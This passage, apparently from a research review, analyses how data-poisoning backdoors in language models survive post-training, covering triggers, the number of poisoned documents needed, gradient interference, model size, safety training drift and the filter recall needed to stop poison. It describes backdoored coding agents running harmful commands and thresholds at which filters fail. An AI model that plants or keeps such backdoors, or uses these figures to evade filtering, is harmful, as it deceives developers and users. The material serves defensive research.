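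Hu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations were more vulnerable to clean post-training because they looked more like what the finished agent would later do. A demonstration teaches a way of responding, and clean post-training teaches other responses to the same kinds of request. A prose statement teaches something closer to a belief. Post-training teaches the model to use its tools but never contradicts that belief, so the model can later act on it in a format that the poison never used.

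Earlier work with harmless rules supports part of this. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that answers in German, without any examples of it doing so. The models could then answer in German when prompted to play that chatbot, even though the prompt did not mention German. This worked only when the training data described each chatbot in many different wordings.

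Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested whether statements can influence a model when demonstrations contradict them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on conversations in which it refused to give medical advice, and added statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements shifted the model toward giving that advice, but fell far short of overriding the demonstrations. The shift was 0.58 nats, which would raise a 1% chance of answering to just under 2%.

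The explanation in terms of beliefs also fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' results, because all their poison took the form of demonstrations, yet three of their four behaviours survived. Perhaps clean training rarely competes with a behaviour like gibberish after a strange trigger, whereas about half of Hu and colleagues' main fine-tuning data taught the correct response to command-line tasks. On that view, poisoned demonstrations lose their effect when clean data cover the same situations. This would fit the interference account, in which updates undo earlier learning only if they act on the same features.

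The experiment also did not isolate the effect of using prose rather than demonstrations. The prose documents came in a wider range of styles, and Berglund and colleagues' results show how much variety can matter. The demonstrations may also have taught the models less. Among the largest models, those given demonstrations already scored only 3.3% at the end of supervised fine-tuning, against 92.0% for those given prose. No earlier measurement shows whether fine-tuning had erased the behaviour or the models had never properly learned it.

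### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues ran their lower-share experiments only once per setting, all with the prose version. In the runs described earlier, the largest model scored 1.4% with the rare string, or about 14 of 1,000 prompts, after 2,500 poisoned documents. Its single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The backdoor was very weak but present, since clean models scored zero.

In further runs, each model trained on an amount of data suited to its size, as in compute-optimal training. With 250 poisoned documents, enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, all five runs ended at zero. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the results did not rise steadily with model size.

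| Model | Training tokens | Poison share | Final success over 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The middle model's result is too odd to show whether dilution cancelled the benefit of size between the two larger models. At 20.8%, it is more than twice the highest result from the three main runs at the same size, even though those models were trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents. The longer clean training in the main runs may have weakened the backdoor, but a lucky seed is at least as likely an explanation, given how widely the repeated runs varied.

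The average final success rate rose with model size for prose poison at a fixed 0.1%. It did not rise with size in the runs where data grew with the model, or for demonstrations of the rare string, where all three sizes ended at 0.0%. Hu and colleagues' claim that success rose with size in every configuration they tried is therefore too broad.

### What the interference theory predicts

The data and the poison share were the same at every size, so the poison had the same utility for all three models. Huang and colleagues' toy theory therefore predicts that success will rise with size, provided the smaller models are too narrow to retain the backdoor reliably. Hu and colleagues similarly hypothesize that larger models may be better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

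The rival explanations, sample efficiency and allocation of capacity, predict the same rise. Hu and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their results do not show whether clean text disturbed the backdoor less in the larger models.

The main runs are also a poor test of forgetting between exposures, which is what the theory is mostly about. Pretraining took about 122,000 steps. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, each step contained roughly four poisoned documents, so the models never went long without seeing one. With only 2,500 poisoned documents in the whole run, the gap would average about 49 steps, which would test forgetting better, but Hu and colleagues trained only the largest model on 100 billion tokens in that setting.

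The differences in width do not match the results very neatly either. The models' internal representations have 1,024, 2,048 and 2,560 units. If the utilities of common features fall as $1/i^2$, the weakest feature a network can hold becomes four times weaker between the first two sizes but only about 1.6 times weaker between the last two. Yet the single-attempt rate for ordinary text rose from 10.9% to 50.9% over that last step. This doesn't refute the theory, because the experiment varied more than width. The largest model's feed-forward layers are 58% wider than the middle model's, and it has 36 layers instead of 28.

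Post-training takes the models further from the theory, which predicts persistence only where later training repeats the common tasks.

### Retention or elicitation

A finished agent can fail to show a backdoor for reasons that have nothing to do with forgetting. It may still contain the rule but not apply it to the request, or not manage to turn it into a command. Researchers call the step from what a model contains to what it does elicitation. As a rough approximation, we can write the single-attempt rate as a product:

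$$A \approx k \cdot s \cdot e$$

Here $k$ is how strongly the model has learned the rule by the end of pretraining, $s$ is the fraction that survives post-training, and $e$ is how readily the surviving rule produces the action. Only $s$ measures persistence. Between the smallest and largest models, $A$ rose about 70-fold for the ordinary-text trigger. That could reflect a roughly fourfold rise in each factor, or increases in $k$ and $e$ alone, with no rise in persistence.

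The results at each stage show why these factors are hard to separate. These rates are averages over 32 attempts for the ordinary-text trigger and prose poison.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

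For the two larger sizes, most of the measured success appeared during clean supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format, and that the backdoor emerges once fine-tuning teaches the model that format. The scores after pretraining therefore can't serve as a baseline. The three 4-billion-parameter runs scored between 1.3% and 85.0% after pretraining, but all finished between 87.9% and 96.7%.

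The format was in place after supervised fine-tuning, so later changes are easier to interpret as persistence. The ordinary-text backdoor barely changed at any model size. The rare-string backdoor faded somewhat, and its final rate was 68% of its rate after supervised fine-tuning in the smallest models, 59% in the middle ones and 80% in the largest. These results only slightly support the idea that larger models keep a backdoor better, especially because the runs varied so much. The large gap between sizes already existed when supervised fine-tuning ended, and the two later stages were short.

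There are good reasons to expect elicitation to improve with size. Larger models are generally better agents. Berglund and colleagues also found that larger GPT-3 and LLaMA models were better at acting on descriptions they had only read in training, which is what the prose poison requires. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the only behaviour with a size trend was repeating a prompt, which takes some skill, unlike producing gibberish. However, Meinke and Evans found that the influence of statements grew surprisingly little between 330 million and 175 billion parameters. Their models had also learned from demonstrations that contradicted the statements, so how much size helps may depend on what else the model has learned.

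Researchers could measure the parts separately with a harmless rule, such as one linking "brindlewick" to German. They could estimate what a model has stored by recording its loss on new sentences that state the rule, before and after post-training. This needs no chat format. They could estimate elicitation by giving clean models of each size the rule in the prompt and counting how often the models follow it. They could also test copies saved during supervised fine-tuning. If the model learns the format early and then slowly forgets the rule, success should rise and then fall, and under the theory the fall should be steeper in smaller models.

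Graf and colleagues came closer to measuring persistence on its own. They compared the probabilities a model gives to two versions of an answer, one favouring each brand. This let them use much the same test before and after supervised fine-tuning, without needing the model to write an answer. At the highest poison share, the larger models kept a smaller fraction of the planted preference.

At the lowest share of poisoned data, 0.001%, the effect after pretraining rose with model size, from 3.0 percentage points in the 65-million-parameter model to 11.2 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. About 2 points remained in both after clean fine-tuning, so the larger model lost about 80% of the effect, compared with about 40% for the smaller one. The remaining effects are small enough for noise to matter, and the larger model had also seen more poisoned data. Even so, the results show that as models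 grow, the effect of poisoning can be larger after pretraining while a smaller fraction of it survives post-training.

Graf and colleagues also tested poison without chat labels. In their two largest models, almost none of its effect survived fine-tuning (0.1 and −0.3 points), while the labelled versions kept 0.9 to 2.8 points. This suggests that looking like ordinary writing is not enough to make poison last, although the unlabelled texts were still questions with answers rather than statements of a rule.

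### Beyond 4 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues went up to 7 billion. Frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. Across three model sizes spanning less than a factor of seven, Hu and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was levelling off. On that basis, they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they say they lack the resources for the pretraining runs needed to confirm this.

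Frontier training also differs in ways that could make backdoors more or less persistent. Developers train larger models on more data, and the only runs by Hu and colleagues that imitate this show no steady trend. Many developers now add a midtraining stage of higher-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor slowly fades during further clean pretraining, but nobody knows how midtraining affects poison.

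Zhang and colleagues endorse testing at full scale whether backdoors survive post-training. Developers could insert harmless backdoors into their large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and test for them at the end of the training pipeline.

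## What later safety training can and cannot overwrite

A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive thousands of clean updates, as one did in Hu and colleagues' agents. Yet 250 steps of fine-tuning nearly removed the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted. Whether a backdoor survives depends less on the amount of later training than on how the updates from the new data relate to what the model learned from the poison. The interference formula describes that relationship for a single update.

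### The effect of one update on a backdoor

Let $L_b$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the planted response to a triggered prompt, and let $g_b$ be its gradient. For one small step on a batch of new, clean data with gradient $g_c$, the formula becomes

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b\cdot g_c$$

The inner product $g_b\cdot g_c$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and the gradients have lengths 2 and 3. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the backdoor does not change. Fine-tuning on arithmetic might come close to this for the "brindlewick" backdoor. If the cosine is −0.5, the product is −3 and the backdoor's loss rises by 0.03, so the model unlearns a little of it. Training the model to answer German questions in English probably has this effect.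 If the cosine is +0.5, the loss falls by 0.03 and the clean data strengthens the backdoor. A developer could accidentally cause this while improving the model's German, since anything that makes German more likely also makes the planted response more likely.

The loss is a poor gauge of a backdoor that the model has learned almost perfectly, because it barely moves at first. Log-odds are easier to follow. Suppose the model chooses between the planted response, with probability $q$, and a normal one, and let $z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Then $g_b = -(1-q)\nabla z$, and one clean step changes the log-odds by

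$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\nabla z\cdot g_c$$

The backdoor works 99.995% of the time at $z = 10$ and still works 95% of the time at $z = 3$. Clean training can therefore lower $z$ by 7 with little change in the success rate, while a further drop of 6 takes the rate from 95% to 5%. This may be why the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' poisoned models looked equally successful before clean training and then faded at different speeds.

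### Why width protects against some training and not other training

Most clean post-training never includes the trigger, so it can weaken the backdoor only through parameters that triggered and ordinary prompts share. That overlap should be smaller in a wider model. In Huang and colleagues' OLMo measurements, the overlap between ordinary text and the rare task varied about 4.5 times less from batch to batch in the larger model.

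If these variations push $z$ up and down at random, the distance it travels grows with the square root of the number of steps. Pushes that are 4.5 times weaker then need about 20 times as many steps to move $z$ equally far. This is only an extrapolation, and it assumes gradients of equal length and independent batches. A steady push in one direction would do far more damage than a random one, because its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps.

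Training that includes the trigger works differently. Suppose a developer adds triggered prompts with normal answers. The loss on these examples is $-\ln(1-q)$, its gradient is $q\nabla z$, and one step changes the log-odds by

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\, q\,\|\nabla z\|^2$$

This can't be positive, whatever the width of the model. The developer's examples and the poison now disagree about the same prompts, so their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Reduced interference offers no protection here, because it depends on the two sets of examples using different features. (Real prompts vary, so a large model might still learn to tell the developer's triggered examples from the attacker's.)

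The factor $q$ also means that the correction weakens as the planted response becomes less likely. Once its probability has fallen to 1%, the correction at each step is about a hundredth as strong as it was at the start. Reinforcement learning has a related limit, since it can penalise only responses that the model produces during training. If no practice task contains the trigger, the planted response probably never appears and so is never penalised.

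### Measuring how well a backdoor will last

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, turned the one-step formula into two measurements. Backdoor strength is $S = -\ln(L_b + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. When a backdoor works nearly always, $S$ is close to the log-odds $z$. Gradient compatibility is

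$$C = \frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|}$$

which is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor's own gradient. A positive $C$ predicts that the next clean update will strengthen the backdoor, and a negative $C$ that it will weaken it. Both measurements require triggered examples, so they are tools for studying known backdoors and not for finding hidden ones.

The researchers worked with coding agents that carried out a harmful command when they read material containing a trigger. To test the two measurements, they made many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned each on clean data. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors worked on 23% of triggered prompts after this training, and the strongest on up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. The controls were approximate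 because changing one property of a model usually changes others. The results still support the formula, at least as a guide to which backdoors will fade.

The main experiment followed three models through a developer's pipeline. Each backdoor started at a 100% success rate. The models went through 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successful agent work, then 150 updates of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The table shows the backdoors' success rates on 100 triggered prompts, with strength and compatibility measured before the clean training.

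| Model | Strength | Compatibility | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |

Even with the weakest of these backdoors, the model gave the planted response an average probability above 99.99%, so comparing success rates would not have shown which backdoor was stronger. The model with the strongest and most compatible backdoor also kept the most of it, but with only three models, this could be chance.

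Reinforcement learning hardly changed the success rates, though in a second test, which placed the trigger earlier in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generally preserves whatever fine-tuning leaves behind, but their settings made that result almost inevitable. The learning rate was at most a hundredth of that used in fine-tuning, and there were a twentieth as many updates, so the summed step size was at least 2,000 times smaller. The practice tasks also contained no triggers. A longer run, or one with triggered tasks, could give quite different results.

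In a smaller experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, clean data helped more when the model had not seen it before. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the success rate only from 20% to 17%. From a copy saved near that point, 3,100 updates on unseen records lowered the rate to 2%, while 800 updates on the old records left it at 16%.

The one-step formula suggests a reason. After about ten passes through the same records, a model predicts them well, so they produce only a small gradient $g_c$, which has little effect on the backdoor whatever the gradient's direction. New records produce larger gradients. But the new records were also of failed attempts at tasks, and the two branches ran for different lengths, so novelty may not be the whole cause. Zhan and colleagues did not check whether the model was still a good coding agent afterwards.

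### The evidence by model size

*Sleeper Agents*, an influential 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, reported that backdoors planted by fine-tuning were more persistent in larger models. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, backdoors that made a model write vulnerable code stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The behaviour increased slightly in one configuration, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be due to noise or the model's improved ability.

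In the newer coding-agent results, backdoor survival does not rise steadily with model size. It was highest in the middle model, but an earlier version of the experiment, in which the datasets partly overlapped, reversed the order of the two smaller models. There, the backdoor kept a 49% success rate in the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% in the 7-billion one. Changing how the researchers divided the data therefore had a larger effect than going from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters.

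The largest model is also a doubtful test of scale. It comes from a newer model family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark coding tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a backdoor in a damaged model may not behave like one in a healthy model of the same size.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found the opposite of the older result in much smaller models. Their backdoor made a model refuse to label the sentiment of a film review. They first fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean examples of the same task, a step they call cleanup, and then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some of the clean reviews. The table covers an ordinary trigger and one they tuned to make the poison easier to learn.

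| Model | Trigger length | Ordinary trigger, before → after cleanup | Tuned trigger, before → after cleanup → after other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 tokens | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% → 15% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 tokens | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 tokens | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% → 17% |

We can't learn much about persistence and size from the ordinary trigger, because the largest model had only half learned it. Its backdoor started at 46%, where the log-odds are close to zero, so later training had little to remove. The tuned trigger gives a fairer comparison because all three models began at 100%, and the gap between the two Qwen models is very large, 91% against 4%. But backdoors that always succeed can still differ greatly in strength, and Cui and colleagues did not report the backdoor's loss. The triggers also differed in length between models.

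The gap disappeared after training on the other tasks, when the two Qwen models had rates of 15% and 17%. The larger model's rate had risen from 4%. If that rise is more than noise, cleanup had partly suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, and some of it returned during the later training.

The same experiments include a backdoor planted by editing the model's weights directly, which seems to last better in the larger models. After cleanup, its success rate was 48% in the smallest model, 53% in the middle one and 54% in the largest. These figures are weak evidence of a trend, because a model with no backdoor would score about 50% if the planted answer was one of the two sentiment labels.

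Differences in the later training may explain part of the conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. General safety training has little in common with a coding backdoor, so it can disturb the backdoor only incidentally, and extra width should help keep the two separate. Cleanup, by contrast, used the same film reviews, instructions and kind of answer as the poison, without the trigger. The clean prompts contained nearly everything the triggered ones relied on, so extra width could do little to separate them. A larger model may also relearn the clean task in fewer steps, which would make each cleanup example more effective. None of the three teams measured gradients across model sizes in a way that could test this.

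Cui and colleagues measured a gradient similarity that only partly fits the one-step formula. For an ordinary trigger that faded from 100% to 70%, the cosine between the poisoned and clean gradients was +0.20, which should mean that clean training strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor with a cosine of 0.60 did not fade at all, so the higher cosine did go with less fading, even though the formula was wrong about the direction of change for the first backdoor. Cui and colleagues took the gradients with respect to the model's final internal representations of the text, not its parameters, and a cosine measured before clean training may change soon after training starts.

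In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that the effectiveness of attacks depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. On this evidence, the number of parameters alone is not enough to predict how long a fine-tuned backdoor will last.

### Do larger models forget less in post-training?

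Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting more broadly in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, comparing nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly after, because an average score can stay the same while a model loses some facts and gains others.

Guessing also produces such changes, so they subtracted an estimate of its effect. With $k$ answer options and accuracies $a$ before and $a'$ after, the expected share of questions that flip from right to wrong by chance is

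$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a)(1-a')}{k-1}$$

A model that scores 70% both times on four-option questions would flip about 3% of them this way. The next table shows the corrected forgetting from instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, in two Qwen2.5 families. The figures in brackets are that forgetting divided by the share of questions the model really knew beforehand.

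| Parameters | General models | Coding models |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8.5% (17%) | 13.0% (27%) |
| 7B | 8.2% (14%) | 10.9% (19%) |
| 14B | 8.0% (11%) | 8.9% (13%) |
| 32B | 6.7% (9%) | 8.4% (12%) |

Larger models forgot less even though they had more to forget, so the headline figures understate the difference. This is consistent with the idea that width reduces interference, but doesn't establish it, since developers may post-train different sizes with different settings. Some of the apparent forgetting is a failure to elicit knowledge the models still have. For example, Harmon and colleagues found coding models that buried correct answers inside programs.

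The trend also fails in some categories. In the general models, forgetting on culture questions was 11.7% at 3 billion parameters and 15.2% at 32 billion. Forgetting in the category labelled "knowledge" rose from 6.8% to 23.4% at 14 billion, then fell to 15.3%. That category mixes factual questions with counting and reading comprehension, so it is hard to say what the models lost. Harmon and colleagues also cite work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

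Benchmark knowledge is an imperfect stand-in for a backdoor because most of it appears many times in pretraining and often again in post-training data. If larger models retain more of it, they may also retain more of what they learned from rare examples, but they may just as well be better at preserving whatever the new data continues to support.

### Do larger models drift back from safety training?

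Models can also lose the behaviour they learn in safety fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that a little further training moves an aligned model back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a model has compressed a large dataset and a small one together, and someone adds a little data of a third kind. Compression of both original datasets changes, but the change for the small one is greater by a factor of roughly

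$$k = \frac{|D_{\text{large}}|}{|D_{\text{small}}|}$$

Ji and colleagues compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of web text and 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, so $k$, the ratio of the two, would be 125. Later training should therefore weaken the effects of fine-tuning about a hundred times as readily as those of pretraining.

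Taken literally, the same law implies that a backdoor is extremely fragile, because Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents held roughly 10,000 times fewer tokens than that fine-tuning set. But later data may never affect the features a backdoor uses, which seems to be what protects it, and the theory leaves this out. It also leaves out the order of training, since it describes a model fitted to all the data at once.

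In the experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but their behaviour worsened faster and ended up worse. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the behaviour of the larger ones worsened faster at first and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

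Ji and colleagues interpret the fast initial fall as a rebound to pretraining. But their second stage taught the bad behaviour directly, and Bowen and colleagues found that larger models often learn harmful examples faster. Faster learning could therefore explain the size trend without any pull from pretraining, though it explains less well why extra good examples left models worse off in the end. Training on neutral text would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that is only a fast learner should keep its behaviour. Ji and colleagues say the relationship between elasticity and model size still needs to be quantified.

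If the rebound is real, fine-tuning a larger model for some harmless purpose might undo safety training sooner than it would in a smaller one. A backdoor that the training had only suppressed could then reappear along with other behaviours from pretraining. The partial return of the backdoor in Cui and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model may be a small example.

### Broader safety data

Safety training works best on bad behaviour that its examples cover. If all the harmful answers concern a subject that comes up in 0.5% of prompts, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 39% chance of including that subject, and a sample of 1,000 has a 99.3% chance. A broader set of safety examples is therefore a realistic remedy for harmful demonstrations that don't depend on a trigger. It should also work in large models, because the safety examples contradict the harmful ones on the prompts where they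 apply.

Broad safety data does much less against a deliberate trigger. If an invented word occurs in one prompt in a billion, a million random safety prompts have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Broad data can still weaken the planted response itself, as Souly and colleagues' German questions did, but only if the data happens to cover that kind of response.

Broad data also protects much of what a model already knows. Harmon and colleagues tested models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on a mixture of reasoning tasks caused 8.4% and 12.6% forgetting in two models, while narrow training on code caused 17.7%. This protection can extend to a backdoor. In one test by Cui and colleagues, the success rate of a particularly durable backdoor fell to 67% after training on programming and mathematics alone. When they mixed in clean film reviews, the model labelled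 sentiment more accurately, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%. The reviews seem to have preserved the features that the backdoor relied on. A developer therefore needs data that is new to the model and contradicts the unwanted behaviour, and variety alone guarantees neither.

### Finding the trigger first

Training against a known trigger should work on models of any width, but the developer first has to find the trigger. Guessing is risky because clean training can teach a model to ignore words that only resemble the trigger, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Safety examples that use similar but incorrect triggers could therefore make a backdoor harder to find while leaving the exact trigger working. It would be sensible to test for this with harmless planted backdoors before relying on guessed triggers.

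An alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. Cui and colleagues tried an existing detector that does this on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it flagged 99% of triggered inputs but also 10% of clean ones. If one prompt in a million carried a trigger, the detector would raise about 100,000 false alarms for every real one it caught. That is far too many for blocking prompts in a deployed model, but the detector could still narrow a search through suspicious training documents, where a person or a second program can check the results.

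Defending at only one stage of training seems insufficient. Li and colleagues tested defences from before, during and after fine-tuning against attacks from other stages, and the defences rarely worked.

### Starting safety training earlier

Developers can also add safety data during pretraining, where it would compete with poison while the model is still forming its features. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to add it by pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Some versions also used special tags to mark unsafe text.

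One model received this material from the start of training. Two others saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and then received the material, while a fourth saw only safe text throughout. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The models that started later also did best after instruction tuning.

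The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but can weaken refusals. Of their tests, this one comes closest to measuring persistence. With ordinary generation, starting at 20% held up best. When they instead used the tags to steer the model away from unsafe continuations as it wrote, starting at the very beginning was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tags meant. A simple classifier could also separate safe from unsafe text more cleanly using the internal activity of models that had started earlier.

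Introducing safety data early did not obviously harm the models' abilities. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when safety data was introduced at the start of training, 36.7% when it was introduced 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. Models that received safety data earlier also refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary generation.

Timing and quantity changed together in this design. Introducing safety data 20% of the way through training leaves 480 billion tokens in which it can appear, while introducing it at 60% leaves 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the only cause. They suggest that a model may integrate safety lessons more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language, but they did not test this.

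Sam and colleagues also tested only one model size and planted no backdoors, so it is unknown whether earlier safety data would weaken a pretraining backdoor or whether the benefit would grow with scale. Introducing safety data early is probably not enough by itself, since the finished model in *Hubble* had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Sam and colleagues kept safety data in the mixture until the end of every run where they introduced it.

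## What data filtering must achieve

Safety training can easily miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, so developers might try to remove the poison before training starts. They already filter web text with programs that score each document and discard those above a cut-off. A filter's recall is the share of bad documents it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of good documents it discards. Making the filter stricter raises both.

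### How much a filter may miss

Suppose somebody plants $M$ poisoned documents and the filter has recall $r$. Then $M(1-r)$ documents survive. If the backdoor needs $T$ documents, the filter defeats it only when

$$r > 1 - \frac{T}{M}$$

If an attacker plants 10,000 poisoned documents and 250 are enough to install a backdoor, as with the gibberish backdoor, the filter's recall must exceed 97.5%. This threshold does not depend on the size of the corpus. If the poisoned share of the corpus mattered instead of the number of poisoned documents, more of them could safely get past the filter in a larger corpus.

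The table gives the recall needed in each case. It assumes 1,000 tokens per document and sets the share threshold at 250 documents in 12 million, roughly the size of the training corpus for Souly and colleagues' smallest model. The last column assumes that the number of poisoned documents matters, but that they occur at a constant rate across the web, so a larger corpus contains more of them.

| Documents in the corpus | 10,000 planted, count matters | 10,000 planted, share matters | 1 in 250,000 poisoned, count matters |
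|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 97.5% | 97.5% | No filter needed |
| 260 million | 97.5% | 46% | 76% |
| 15 billion | 97.5% | No filter needed | 99.6% |

For simple backdoors, the evidence suggests that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the corpus, although nobody has tested shares as low as those in the bottom row. If this holds, the last column is worrying, because the fraction of poison that a filter can safely miss falls in inverse proportion to the size of the corpus.

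A safer target is 100 surviving documents rather than 250, because the gibberish attack failed at every model size with 100. Meeting that target requires a recall of 99%. This figure assumes the filter's mistakes are random, but documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter that catches 99% of bad documents on average might still miss almost all of one attacker's.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a filter discards about a million good documents out of 100 million. If 10,000 documents are poisoned and the filter catches 99% of them, about one in a hundred discarded documents is poisoned. False alarms cluster around text that resembles what the filter is meant to catch, so they could remove much of the training data on a useful subject, whereas losing a random 1% of web text would do little harm.

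Developers can combine filters, but they have to choose which error to reduce. Suppose one filter catches 90% of the poison and another 80%, each with a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent. Discarding every document that either filter flags catches 98% of the poison but also removes about 2 million good documents in 100 million. Discarding only the documents that both flag removes about 10,000 good documents but catches 72% of the poison, so 2,800 of 10,000 poisoned documents survive.

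### Removing a subject from pretraining

The best-documented filters target a subject, not a backdoor. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon, using safer knowledge as a stand-in. They first checked each document against a list of keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, passed without further checks. They then ran a small classifier on the rest and discarded the documents it labeled unsafe. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

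This two-stage design discards only documents that both filters flag, so it keeps more good documents but has lower recall. In the data for the final part of training, the keywords flagged 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier cut the discarded share to 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter omitted the classifier and discarded everything the keywords flagged. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% for the biology filter, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

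A filter with 98% recall would miss 200 of 10,000 poisoned documents, which is within the uncertain range of 100 to 250. But the 98% figure applies only to documents on the subject the filter targets. The "brindlewick" pages would contain none of the biology keywords, so all of them would pass.

The filter worked well on the subject it targeted. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored near chance on the harder form of the biology test, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material the filter had removed, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only after pretraining could resist.

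Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Filtering has this advantage over safety training because a model cannot recover something it never learned unless new data teaches it. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, and none of the tested defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model size, so their results do not show how the effect changes with scale.

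### Filtering single tokens

Discarding whole documents throws away useful text when only a few sentences are bad, and it misses short bad passages in documents that look harmless overall. Models can learn from such passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and filter individual tokens instead. They aimed to train a model that knows biology but not medicine, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

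To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They selected 600 features related to medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the whole corpus. In one version of the method, the flagged tokens stay in the new model's input, but predicting them contributes no gradient. In another, a placeholder replaces the flagged tokens.

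Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on compute-optimal amounts of data. They estimated that an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the largest trained with document filtering. Both gaps in computation widened as models grew, and the largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

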